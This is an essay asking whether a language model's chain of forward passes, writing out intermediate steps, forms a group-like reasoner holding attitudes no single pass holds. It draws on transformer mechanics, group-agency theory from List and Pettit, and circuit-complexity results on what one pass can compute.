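# Inferences that language models complete only by writing out steps, and whether they show a chain of computations holding attitudes of its own

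## Forward passes, written steps and the argument to be tested

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Such models complete some inferences only when they can write out the intermediate steps. For example, a model answers correctly when asked who performed the song "Imagine" (John Lennon) and who John Lennon's spouse is (Yoko Ono). The same model may get "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" wrong if it must reply at once, but it succeeds if it can first write that the performer is John Lennon. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) use this question to introduce the gap in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

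The gap raises a philosophical puzzle. A computer runs the network many times to write an answer in steps, and each run does only part of the work. If the series of runs gets from the two facts to the conclusion but no single run does, then perhaps the series has made an inference that none of the runs made. Whether it has depends partly on what a run is and what it leaves for the next.

### How a transformer writes text

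Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes a whole stretch of text in parallel. The computer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word and the question mark counts as one token, the example question has ten. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its place in the sequence, then passes the ten vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in ten vectors and outputs ten, so each token position keeps its own vector, which the layers add to in turn. Pythia-70m, a small model used as the worked example in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), has six layers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

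A layer has two parts, feed-forward and attention. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, and attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines attention formally. From the running vector at position $i$, the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It scores each position $j$ by how well that position's key matches the query, $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key. It turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one, then adds a transformed version of the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$ to the vector at position $i$. The sum stops at $i$, so a position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. In the example, the position of "Imagine" can draw on "performer"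 to its left, and the question mark can draw on whatever the layers have computed at "Imagine".

After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass, or pass for short, is one run through the layers, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. Ordinary code then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and starts another pass on the longer text. If $F(w)$ is the token the system picks after text $w$, each pass replaces $w$ with $w$ followed by $F(w)$.

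The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026), in *Where is it like to be a language model?*, prints this loop as a short program in which the network occupies a single line. The loop lies outside the pass, and nothing inside a pass indicates whether another will follow. The next pass receives the text but not the probabilities behind it. If a pass gives "John" a probability of 0.7 and "Paul" 0.1, and the draw lands on "Paul", the text will contain "Paul" and no sign that "John" was more likely.

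When a model uses the loop to write intermediate steps before its answer, those steps are its chain of thought. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) calls a question like the one about "Imagine" a two-hop query and its unstated middle term, John Lennon, the bridge entity. A model performs latent composition when it combines the two facts without writing the bridge entity, and written composition when it writes "John Lennon" before going on to "Yoko Ono".

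### Why a written step can make a difference

Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers or across to later positions, but never down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in a transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through a written token.

Balesni and colleagues show why this could matter for a two-hop question. Latent composition takes two lookups in a fixed order, the performer first and the spouse second. Suppose the network stores "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" in its 20th layer and "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono" in its 10th. By the time the name John Lennon is available, the pass has already gone by the layer that could have used it. Moving to a later position does not help, because the 10th layer there can draw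 only on what earlier positions had reached on entering their own 10th layer. Writing the name does help. Once "John Lennon" is part of the text it enters at the bottom of the stack like any other words, and the 10th layer gets its chance. (Trained networks may well store a fact in several places, so the picture describes one way to fail, and experiments have to establish how often models fail like this.)

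The same point holds for answers of any length. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measure the longest run of computing steps that does not pass through a written token. This is a version of serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, which complexity theorists measure as circuit depth. Sheffield and colleagues find that when a model reasons in ordinary language, the longest such run in a whole answer is no longer than in a single pass.

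Some recent models depart from the standard design. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends its vectors through one block of layers several times before it writes a token. This looping makes each pass longer without adding passes. How much longer is not public, though Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as putting the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Experimental "latent reasoning" models depart further. They feed a vector back to the bottom of the stack in place of a token, so one step can build on another with no words between them.

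### What one pass leaves for the next

Later passes use the text and also cached states, which are the stored keys and values from earlier positions. They read these states directly through attention. No position draws on later ones, so adding a token to the end of a text leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged, and the computer can store them instead of recomputing them.

*PrefillShare* (2026) has a compact notation for the procedure. The run over the prompt is $(y_1, C_n) = F(X, \varnothing)$, where $F$ is the network together with the choice of token. $F$ takes the prompt $X$ and an empty cache, and gives the first new token $y_1$ and a cache $C_n$ that covers the prompt's $n$ positions. Each later run is $(y_t, \Delta C_t) = F(y_{t-1}, C_{n+t-2})$, which takes only the latest token and the cache so far, and gives the next token and the cache for one more position. If the model answers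 the example question with just "John Lennon. Yoko Ono", and each name and the full stop is one token, the runs go as follows.

| Run | Tokens it processes | Cached positions it reads | Token it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the ten tokens of the question | none | John |
| 2 | John | 1–10 | Lennon |
| 3 | Lennon | 1–11 | full stop |
| 4 | full stop | 1–12 | Yoko |
| 5 | Yoko | 1–13 | Ono |

When the model answers at once, run 1 has to give "Yoko" itself.

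The cache is far larger than the text. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, put it at roughly 320 KiB per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. A token from a vocabulary of 250,000, about the size Sloan gives for Google's Gemini, carries at most 18 bits. Most of the intermediate vectors are lost when a pass ends, but the keys and values remain, so *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) oversimplifies when it describes the internal states of a pass as gone once the pass ends.

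Sloan still thinks the cache is irrelevant, and he has a good argument. With the cache switched off, the model gives exactly the same response, only more slowly. The network can always recompute the stored states from the text, so the text and the network's fixed weights already determine everything in them. The stored states also do not provide a way around the order of the layers, because a later pass can read the 20th layer's keys and values only in its own 20th layer. The argument does not establish how much a later pass actually takes from the words "John Lennon" and how much it takes from states that earlier passes computed on the way to writing them.

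### Three computations that go by the name of a single pass

The claim that "a single pass" cannot make some inference is ambiguous, because "a single pass" could mean any of three computations.

In one sense, a forward pass is the computation at a single position, such as the column of vectors that starts from the song title "Imagine" and rises to the top layer. Biran and colleagues single out two such columns in a two-hop prompt, at the last token of the title and at the last token of the whole prompt, because a model could work out "John Lennon" at the first and "Yoko Ono" at the second. But if each column were a pass, several passes could jointly produce even an answer given without written steps. Candidates for group inference would then turn up almost everywhere a transformer writes a sentence, and they would be too easy to find to be interesting.

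Another is the prompt run (run 1 in the table). It processes the whole question, includes the columns at all ten positions and every exchange between them, and ends with the first token of the answer.

The last is a later run, such as run 4, which writes "Yoko". It computes only one new column, at a full stop, and takes everything else it needs from the cache. If we count only that column, run 4 did very little to get from the two facts to the conclusion. Without a cache, the same token would come from a run over all thirteen tokens, but "John Lennon" is already part of the text that run is given, so it has to look up only one fact.

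Forward passes should be counted by where the system picks a token, not by how the computer schedules its work. Li and colleagues note that a system may process a prompt in more than one pass, and *An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stage that cuts long prompts into segments and processes each one using the cached states of those before it. The system produces no token between segments and feeds nothing back into the bottom layer, so processing the whole prompt is best treated as one pass.

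Experiments that demand an immediate answer usually test the prompt run. For instance, Balesni and colleagues instruct the model to give only the answer, and they choose invented names that are each one token in Meta's Llama 3 vocabulary, so this model's whole answer is a single token. When the answer is longer, as with "Yoko Ono", the first name nearly settles whether the model is right.

### The argument

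The thing that might hold an inference of its own is the chain: all the passes made in answering one prompt, together with the tokens they write and the internal states they store. (The chain of thought is only the text of the intermediate steps.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a precise way to picture it. They treat a model's whole response as one large circuit, made of copies of the same network, in which each copy receives the prompt and the outputs of all the copies before it. The argument then runs:

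1. No single pass derives the conclusion from the premises.
2. The chain does.
3. A derivation that a whole completes, and that none of its parts completes, is the whole's own inference.
4. Whoever completes an inference holds its conclusion.

Therefore, the chain holds an attitude that no pass holds.

A chain-level attitude is a belief or judgement that belongs to the chain but to none of its passes. In the example, it would be the belief that Yoko Ono is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

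Assessing premise 1 requires theorems about what a fixed number of layers can compute (the usual upper bound is a class of problems called TC0) and tests in which models must answer at once. Premise 2 requires experiments that alter the written steps or the cached states and check whether the answer changes too. Premise 3 requires philosophical argument about groups, above all about the autonomy thesis, which says that a group's attitude to a proposition need not be a function of its members' attitudes to that proposition. Premise 4 requires an account of what inferring is and whether whoever infers always ends up with a belief.

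A pass can give the right token without deriving the answer, either because the training text contained the two-hop question and its answer or because "Yoko Ono" is a good guess whenever "Imagine" and "spouse" appear together. Biran and colleagues screen for such shortcuts by deleting part of the question. If a model still answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is", they discard the item. Premise 1 can mean that no pass in this chain derived the conclusion, or, more strongly, that no pass of this network could have. An experiment on one question is relevant to the weaker claim, and a theorem is relevant to the stronger one if its assumptions hold.

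The argument moves from premise 1, that no pass derives the conclusion, to its last line, that no pass holds it, but one can hold a conclusion without having derived it. Someone who reads the first half of a proof in a colleague's notebook and finishes the proof ends up believing the theorem. Run 4 may likewise hold "Yoko Ono" after doing only the last part of the derivation. For the last line to follow, we must also assume that a pass could come to hold the conclusion only by deriving it from both facts.

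Sloan would reject the argument at an earlier step. He considers whether the passes form a cooperative society, like a swarm of honey bees in which the swarm, not the bee, is the real organism. He rejects this idea because a single pass is coherent and useful by itself, and people would still consult a model restricted to one-token replies. This is a fair reason to doubt that passes relate to a chain as bees relate to a swarm, but a weaker reason to doubt premise 3, since committee members also manage well alone and committees are the standard example of a group with judgements of its own.

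## What it takes for a group to hold an attitude its members lack

Three workers can reach a decision by majority vote that all three oppose, even if no one miscounts or changes their mind. Philosophers who think groups have judgements of their own rely heavily on cases like this. Premise 3 of the argument about chains, that when only the whole completes a derivation, the inference is the whole's own, requires something like their view.

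### The discursive dilemma

The problem first came up in law. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that a court's verdict can depend on whether its judges vote on the verdict itself or on the issues that decide it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, borrow one of their examples, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

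| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court follows the majority on every question, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court could avoid this by voting on liability alone, in which case the defendant would not be liable. Or it could follow the premise-based procedure, voting on the contract and on the breach and deducing the verdict from the results, in which case the defendant would be liable.

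A group that reasons together about connected questions can let its view on each question follow its members' votes and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and risk overruling its members. List and Pettit call this choice the discursive dilemma because any group that reasons together in this way can face it.

The court example does not yet give us an attitude that no member holds, since judge 3 also thinks the defendant liable. Adding judges would not help as long as there are only two premises. The majority that accepts one premise must share at least one member with the majority that accepts the other. That member accepts both premises and so, if consistent, the conclusion as well.

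With three premises, a group can hold an attitude that none of its members holds. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
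|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three workers reject the conclusion. (Three judges would be in the same position if liability depended on three findings.) Under the premise-based procedure, a chairperson takes a show of hands on each premise, deduces the conclusion from the results and announces that the group will give up the pay rise. Pettit points out that at that moment no worker intends the group to do so. The decision later causes the workers to form intentions to go along with it.

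The workers are a contrary-verdict case: a group that judges a proposition true although its members judge it false.

Pettit argues that groups with a purpose accept this because they make decisions over time, and their earlier decisions constrain later ones. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. A majority may well favour that too, even if every member has a coherent budget in mind, because the three majorities can consist of different people. A party that announced all three policies would be ridiculed, so it has to let its earlier decisions settle at least some later questions.

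It does not have to do so every time, because a party can also keep its views consistent by reversing an earlier decision. The workers, for example, could decide on reflection that the danger is not so serious. Townsend, in *Groups with minds of their own making*, describes a procedure from Pettit's later work that allows this. The group takes a straw vote and records the majority view on each question without ratifying it yet. When the members see that the recorded views conflict, they reconsider all of them and change whichever ones the evidence counts against. The group's consistency then depends on its members monitoring the views it is about to adopt, whereas the chairperson only has to apply a rule.

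### The impossibility theorem

The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no rule in a large family of voting rules can always both respect the members' views and keep the group consistent.

They represent each person $i$ by the set $\Phi_i$ of propositions that the person accepts. The agenda contains at least two basic propositions $P$ and $Q$, their conjunction $P \wedge Q$, and its negation $\neg(P \wedge Q)$. A set of judgements is complete if it contains, for every proposition on the agenda, either that proposition or its negation. It is consistent if it never contains both. It is deductively closed if it contains everything on the agenda that follows from its members. An aggregation function $F$ takes everyone's sets, $(\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_n)$, and gives a single set $\Phi$ for the group. List and Pettit place three conditions on $F$:

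- Universal domain: $F$ works for every possible combination of individual sets, provided each is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which set.
- Systematicity: if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group treats the two alike, and the same rule applies whatever the votes turn out to be.

No function that meets these conditions always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set.

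To prove this for three people, suppose the first accepts both $P$ and $Q$, the second only $P$, and the third only $Q$. Then $P$, $Q$ and $\neg(P \wedge Q)$ each have two supporters. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted $\neg(P \wedge Q)$, so completeness requires it to accept $P \wedge Q$. But $P$ follows from $P \wedge Q$, and the group has not accepted $P$. Two-thirds majority and unanimity rules also meet the three conditions, so they fail too.

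A group that wants rational judgements must therefore give up one of the conditions, and the choice matters for the argument about chains. It can give up anonymity by appointing one person to decide everything. It can give up universal domain if its members' opinions are alike enough. List and Pettit describe a case where the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every question. Either way the group is consistent, but some member shares all its judgements.

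The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it settles premises by voting and conclusions by deduction. List and Pettit admit that systematicity is the most controversial of the three conditions, and it is hard to see why a court should treat a verdict in the same way as the findings that support it. Only this route leaves the group with a judgement that none of its members shares. So the theorem rules out an easy way for groups to avoid having judgements of their own, but it does not prove that they have any, since a group acquires one only if it adopts a procedure that can produce one.

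### Supervenience without a matching vote

*Group agency and supervenience* (List and Pettit, 2006) reaches a more general conclusion, the autonomy thesis. The thesis is that a rational group's judgement on a proposition cannot in general be a function of its members' judgements on that proposition.

The workers' votes on the pay sacrifice do not determine the group's judgement on it. In Pettit's table, all three workers reject the sacrifice, but the group accepts it. If all three had rejected every premise, they would also have rejected the sacrifice, and so would the group. The votes on the conclusion are the same in both cases, but the group's judgement is different.

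The group's judgement still supervenes on what its members contribute, meaning that it cannot change unless something about them changes. List and Pettit call this relation "setwise" because the group's judgements depend on the members' whole sets of judgements, across many propositions. In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), they call it holistic supervenience. In the notation of the theorem, $\Phi$ is a function of $(\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_n)$, but whether $\Phi$ contains a given proposition is not a function of which members' sets contain it. Pettit adds that the group's judgements also depend on the members' willingness to follow the procedure. Copying every worker's judgements and that willingness would therefore also copy the group's decision.

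This makes the autonomy thesis more modest than the phrase "minds of their own" suggests. This kind of autonomy is also not enough for a group attitude. A pollster could ask a thousand strangers about three premises, take the majority answer to each, and deduce a conclusion that none of the strangers accepts. That conclusion would not be a function of the strangers' views on it, but they would not have come to believe anything together.

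In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List distinguishes aggregate attitudes from corporate ones. An aggregate attitude summarizes individual attitudes, as a poll result does, and an observer can construct one for any collection of people. A corporate attitude belongs to a group that is itself an agent, which for List means that the group has goals and beliefs about its surroundings, and can act on those goals in light of those beliefs. He suggests that a rule like the premise-based procedure yields views the group might rationally endorse if it were such an agent.

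A chain would have to hold something like a corporate attitude, and List's conditions for agency are not hard to meet. He allows that a thermostat may count as a trivial case. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) also includes some robots and AI systems. But a definition that covers a thermostat may also cover a single forward pass, in which case it gives no reason to attribute attitudes to the chain rather than to the pass.

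### Groups whose members have no view

The runs in a chain are more like a group that divides a task among its members than a group that votes. In the "Imagine" example, run 1 takes in the question and gives "John", and run 4 takes in one more token and gives "Yoko". No step collects the runs' opinions on who the performer's spouse is. When a group divides a task so that it reaches a conclusion on which no single member has a view, it is a no-verdict case.

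The best-known description of such work is *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a US Navy ship. Near land, two sailors, one on each side of the bridge, take the bearings of landmarks. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and a plotter draws each one as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross. The sailors can take bearings without knowing where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmarks.

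John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them had all the evidence for its result, because the experiment needed more time and more kinds of expertise than one person has. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knowledge belongs to the community. Alexander Bird takes the second option further in *Social Knowing* (2010). He imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery in a little-read journal and dies, and then everyone else who read the paper dies or forgets it. Bird holds that the scientific community still knows the result, because the paper is still available to anyone who needs it.

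These cases are often cited together, but the members lack something different in each. Hardwig's physicists each lack the full evidence, though each may believe the result. In Bird's example, nobody living has the belief. On Hutchins's ship, most of the navigation team have no view on the ship's position, but the plotter forms one when he sees where the lines cross and marks the spot. It is only before this that no member has a view.

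The chain is most like the ship. Its early passes contribute something other than the answer, they leave a written record, and a later pass uses the record to produce the answer. If the pass that writes "Yoko" thereby holds the conclusion, as the plotter does, then a member of the chain has the attitude and the chain is not needed as a further holder. If no pass holds anything, the text is more like Bird's journal, with the answer on the page and no reader. (A pass that must answer at once and gets the answer wrong might seem to be a dissenting judge, but only if giving a wrong token amounts to judging.)

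This weakens the support that the discursive dilemma can give premise 3. The example of the workers is persuasive because the group and its members disagree, so the group's judgement cannot just be the members' judgement. But passes that have no view on the answer do not disagree with the chain. The impossibility theorem does not apply to them either, because it concerns ways of combining complete sets of judgements on a shared agenda, and a pass that only supplies "John" has no such set. List and Pettit note that the theorem still holds if less well-behaved members are included alongside the rational ones, but a chain made up only of specialists has no rational members.

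The autonomy thesis does carry over in a thin sense. If the sailors taking bearings had sighted different landmarks, the team would have reached a different position, although those sailors would have had no view on the position in either case. Pettit also allows for divided work, noting that a group may consist of subunits that take no active part in one another's decisions. His party is a fairly good model of a chain in another respect, since earlier decisions stay on the record and later ones must take account of them.

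Passes might also be more like neurons than like sailors. List compares a group's beliefs to a person's, which belong to the person and not to any particular set of neurons. It is ordinary for a person to believe something that no neuron believes. If passes are like neurons, it is easy to show that they lack the attitude but hard to show that the chain has one. If they are more like people, as Sloan's point about the usefulness of a single pass might suggest, they could hold the conclusion themselves.

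### The objection that group attitudes are shorthand

Many philosophers think that talk of group beliefs is a convenient way of talking about the people in them. The usual source for this view is Anthony Quinton, quoted by both Pettit and List, who called such talk "plainly metaphorical". He thought that saying the working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most workers are.

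Pettit replies with the example of the workers who own their company. Their group accepts the pay sacrifice although every one of them rejects it, so saying that the group accepts it cannot mean that all or most of them do. He does not think it would help Quinton to require that members be aware of one another's attitudes, because a group could meet that condition and still adopt whatever the latest majority favours, and so contradict itself from one month to the next. Pettit holds that only a system whose attitudes are rationally coherent counts as a subject. It must tend to give up a belief when it meets contrary evidence, and to draw the consequences of the beliefs it keeps. List adds that Quinton's example, the working class, is convenient for his view because it is far less organised than a court or a company.

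The reply works against the claim that group attitudes are summaries of members' attitudes, but it does not rule out a subtler translation, on which "the group accepts the sacrifice" means that the members have agreed to follow a procedure and that the procedure, given their votes, selects the sacrifice. This translation is entirely about the members, though not about their attitudes to the sacrifice. Since Pettit accepts that everything about the group supervenes on its members, he cannot object that the translation leaves something out. He has to argue that the group's attitudes explain things that a description of the members does not.

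Whether groups hold attitudes their members lack is still in dispute. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, describes the realist position as the claim that some groups form and act on attitudes in ways that can't be explained at the level of individuals. But worker A thinks the danger from electricity is serious and opposes the sacrifice because she expects the measure to fail. If she sees how the votes are going, she can vote "no" on the danger, so that the premise loses by two votes to one and the group rejects the sacrifice. To explain that decision, we need to know about her and what she wanted. An account that mentions only the group's reasons will make the decision look like a sincere judgement that the danger isn't serious.

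Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that we do not need group agents. Drawing on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how humans evolved to hunt and live together, she treats collective behaviour as the result of individuals aligning their intentions. On her account, a group's members must at least all want to belong to it. Passes do not want this, so a chain would not even be a group in her sense. This weakens the case for the chain holding attitudes less than it might seem, because her account is about how people cooperate, and the comparison with neurons does not require parts that cooperate. But the problem also affects Pettit's account, because he explains a group's shared purpose through the conventions its members accept.

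Kirk Ludwig presents the most serious challenge for cases of divided work. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), he argues that when we say a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several agents contributed to the solution, even if none of them could have solved it alone. Similarly, when a crew raises a mast too heavy for any one sailor, we don't conclude that the crew is an additional agent. Pettit's reply to Quinton does not help here, because it requires a conflict between the group's verdict and its members' verdicts, and a navigation team has no such conflict. The need for several contributors is by itself very weak evidence that the group holds an attitude. Ludwig rejects the step in Premise 3 from a joint derivation to an inference that belongs to the whole.

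Other critics concede that a group can have a stance but say that the stance is acceptance, not belief. People accept a proposition when they adopt it as a basis for action, which they can do at will. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent while believing the opposite. Beliefs form in response to evidence, without a decision. On this view, the workers' group has adopted a policy of treating the sacrifice as worthwhile.

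Pettit concedes part of this. A group of his kind has no perception or memory of its own, and its judgements do not come in degrees of confidence. List and Pettit likewise model judgement on acts of assent. But Pettit argues that if a group's states respond to evidence and guide its actions as beliefs do, there is no good reason to say that it only appears to have beliefs. On his view, a state is a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. If that is right, the critics' distinction depends on how a given group behaves, and a group that adopts views only when they suit it would not believe them. For the chain, the objection matters less than it might, because a chain-level attitude can be a judgement as well as a belief.

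One part of Pettit's defence is harder to apply to a chain. He answers the worry that a group's judgements have no definite content by saying that they take their content from the words its members use. He assumes that the members already mean something by their words. Anyone who claims that a chain's judgements have definite content will need a different account of why "Yoko Ono" in its output refers to anyone, perhaps one that starts from the people who wrote the training text.

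### Four tests for a chain

The arguments above about groups suggest four tests of whether a chain holds an attitude that its passes lack, though none of the philosophers discussed lists them in this form.

1. The members lack the attitude. The court in the contract case fails this test because of judge 3, and the navigation team fails it because of the plotter. For a chain, it is not enough that the prompt run cannot answer at once. The pass that finally writes the answer must not hold the conclusion either.

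2. The organisation, and not chance, fixes the group's attitude. List contrasts a company with a crowd of pedestrians whose movements happen to cause a stampede. Pettit also considers the requirement that a subject's behaviour come from its own internal organisation and not from remote control or advance rigging. A chain that guesses "Yoko Ono" fails this test. So does one in which the answer was settled before the steps were written, like a committee that meets only to produce minutes for a decision already taken. If the steps do the work, then changing "John Lennon" in the text to another performer should change the answer to that performer's spouse.

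3. The attitude guides later reasoning and action. This is what separates Pettit's party from the pollster's strangers, and it is also where belief and mere output come apart. The test is awkward for a short chain. By definition the chain ends when the model has answered the prompt, so a conclusion that comes last has nothing left to guide. "John Lennon" does better than "Yoko Ono" here, because later passes go on to use it. In a longer piece of work the model might rely on a conclusion many steps later, or withdraw it when it meets contrary evidence, as the workers would in a straw vote.

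4. Ascribing the attitude explains something that the members' states do not. Supervenience makes this test easy to misread. A complete description of every pass, with all the text and cached states, determines everything the chain does, just as a complete description of the workers determines their group's decision. The test is whether "the chain has concluded that the spouse is Yoko Ono" lets us predict or explain a pattern that we would miss by looking at what each pass takes in and gives out. If the written words and the pass that reads them explain the pattern equally well, Ludwig's several contributors are enough.

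## What complexity theory proves about one pass and about many

On the stronger reading of premise 1, no single pass of the network could derive the conclusion. Establishing this requires a theorem, because a model that fails to answer a question in one pass might succeed after more training. Complexity theory provides such theorems for some problems, under some assumptions. It studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires as the input gets longer, so its results cover every transformer of a given design, however well trained.

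### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns its input bits into one new bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which is how long the computation takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready.

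Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists match a problem with a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$, and ask how their size and depth grow with $n$. Growth is "polynomial" if it is no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

| Class | What is enough to solve its problems |
|---|---|
| AC0 | circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that can take any number of inputs |
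| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates, which give 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 |
| NC1 | circuits of polynomial size with two-input gates, whose depth grows in proportion to $\log n$ |
| L | a step-by-step program whose working memory grows in proportion to $\log n$ |
| P | a step-by-step program whose running time is polynomial |

Each class contains the ones above it. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because a TC0 family can tell whether the number of 1s in its input is odd or even and no AC0 family can. Nobody has proved that any class after TC0 is strictly larger than the one before it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 equals P is open, though most theorists would be astonished if it did.

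In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a transformer answering at once can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and "log precision", meaning that each number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, about as many as it takes to write down a position in a text of length $n$.

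The proof replaces every operation in a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. The feed-forward part only does arithmetic on short numbers. Attention is harder because it averages over up to $n$ positions, and the circuit has to count to add $n$ numbers in a fixed number of steps, which majority gates make possible. Each layer becomes a block of some constant depth $c$, so a network with $\ell$ layers becomes a circuit of depth about $c\ell$. A longer prompt makes this circuit wider but no deeper.

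Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that a transformer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, cannot get beyond AC0 in one pass. AC0 is a smaller class than TC0. They also note that the older TC0 proofs assume sums are computed exactly and rounded once at the end, whereas computers round after each addition. They show that the TC0 limit still holds with this rounding for fixed-point numbers, but leave open the case of log-precision floating-point numbers.

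TC0 still includes multiplying and dividing $n$-digit numbers, and Li and colleagues show that log-precision transformers with long enough vectors can solve everything in it. A pass can do a great deal of work in parallel, but it has no room for long sequences of steps that each depend on the one before.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A prompt lists swaps, such as "swap the cups in places 1 and 2", and asks for the final arrangement. A model that writes steps can put down the arrangement after every swap:

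| Swap | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| places 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| places 1 and 5 | A E D C B |

The model needs only the row above and the next swap to write a new row. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so if each arrangement had its own token, the model could handle each swap in one pass. A thousand swaps would take more passes than four, but no pass would require more serial work.

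A model that must answer at once has the same number of layers for a thousand swaps as for four. The mathematician David Barrington proved in 1986 that a closely related problem is as hard as any in NC1. The problem is to tell whether a list of rearrangements returns five objects to their original order. Very simple circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into such a list, so if a TC0 family could handle lists of every length, all of NC1 would fall inside TC0. Li and colleagues conclude that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem at every length, but one that writes a step for each rearrangement can. (Swaps are no easier than other rearrangements, because four swaps at most will produce any order of five cups. With four cups the whole problem falls inside TC0 and the argument fails.)

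The words "at every length" matter because the swaps don't have to be worked through one at a time. We could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once, then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can exploit this kind of structure. Depth that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough, and a network of fixed depth $d$ can handle lengths up to $2^{O(d)}$. If each round took two layers, 32 layers would be enough for 65,536 swaps.

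The theorem rules out a single network of fixed depth that gets every list of swaps right, but it does not identify a particular list that a particular network must get wrong. Running the same block of layers several times before each token, as GPT-6 Astra does, does not remove this limit unless the number of repetitions grows with the length of the text. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in that length to match a little extra depth.

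### How much the written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the set of problems that some transformer can solve if it may write $t(n)$ tokens before it answers. They prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

and also that $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$. $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and $\mathsf{SPACE}(s)$ those it can solve with about $s$ cells of tape. The tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

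A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a fixed set of internal states and a head that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. To prove the inclusion on the left, Merrill and Sabharwal build a transformer that simulates one step of the machine with each pass. A transformer has no tape, so they have each token record only what changed: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved.

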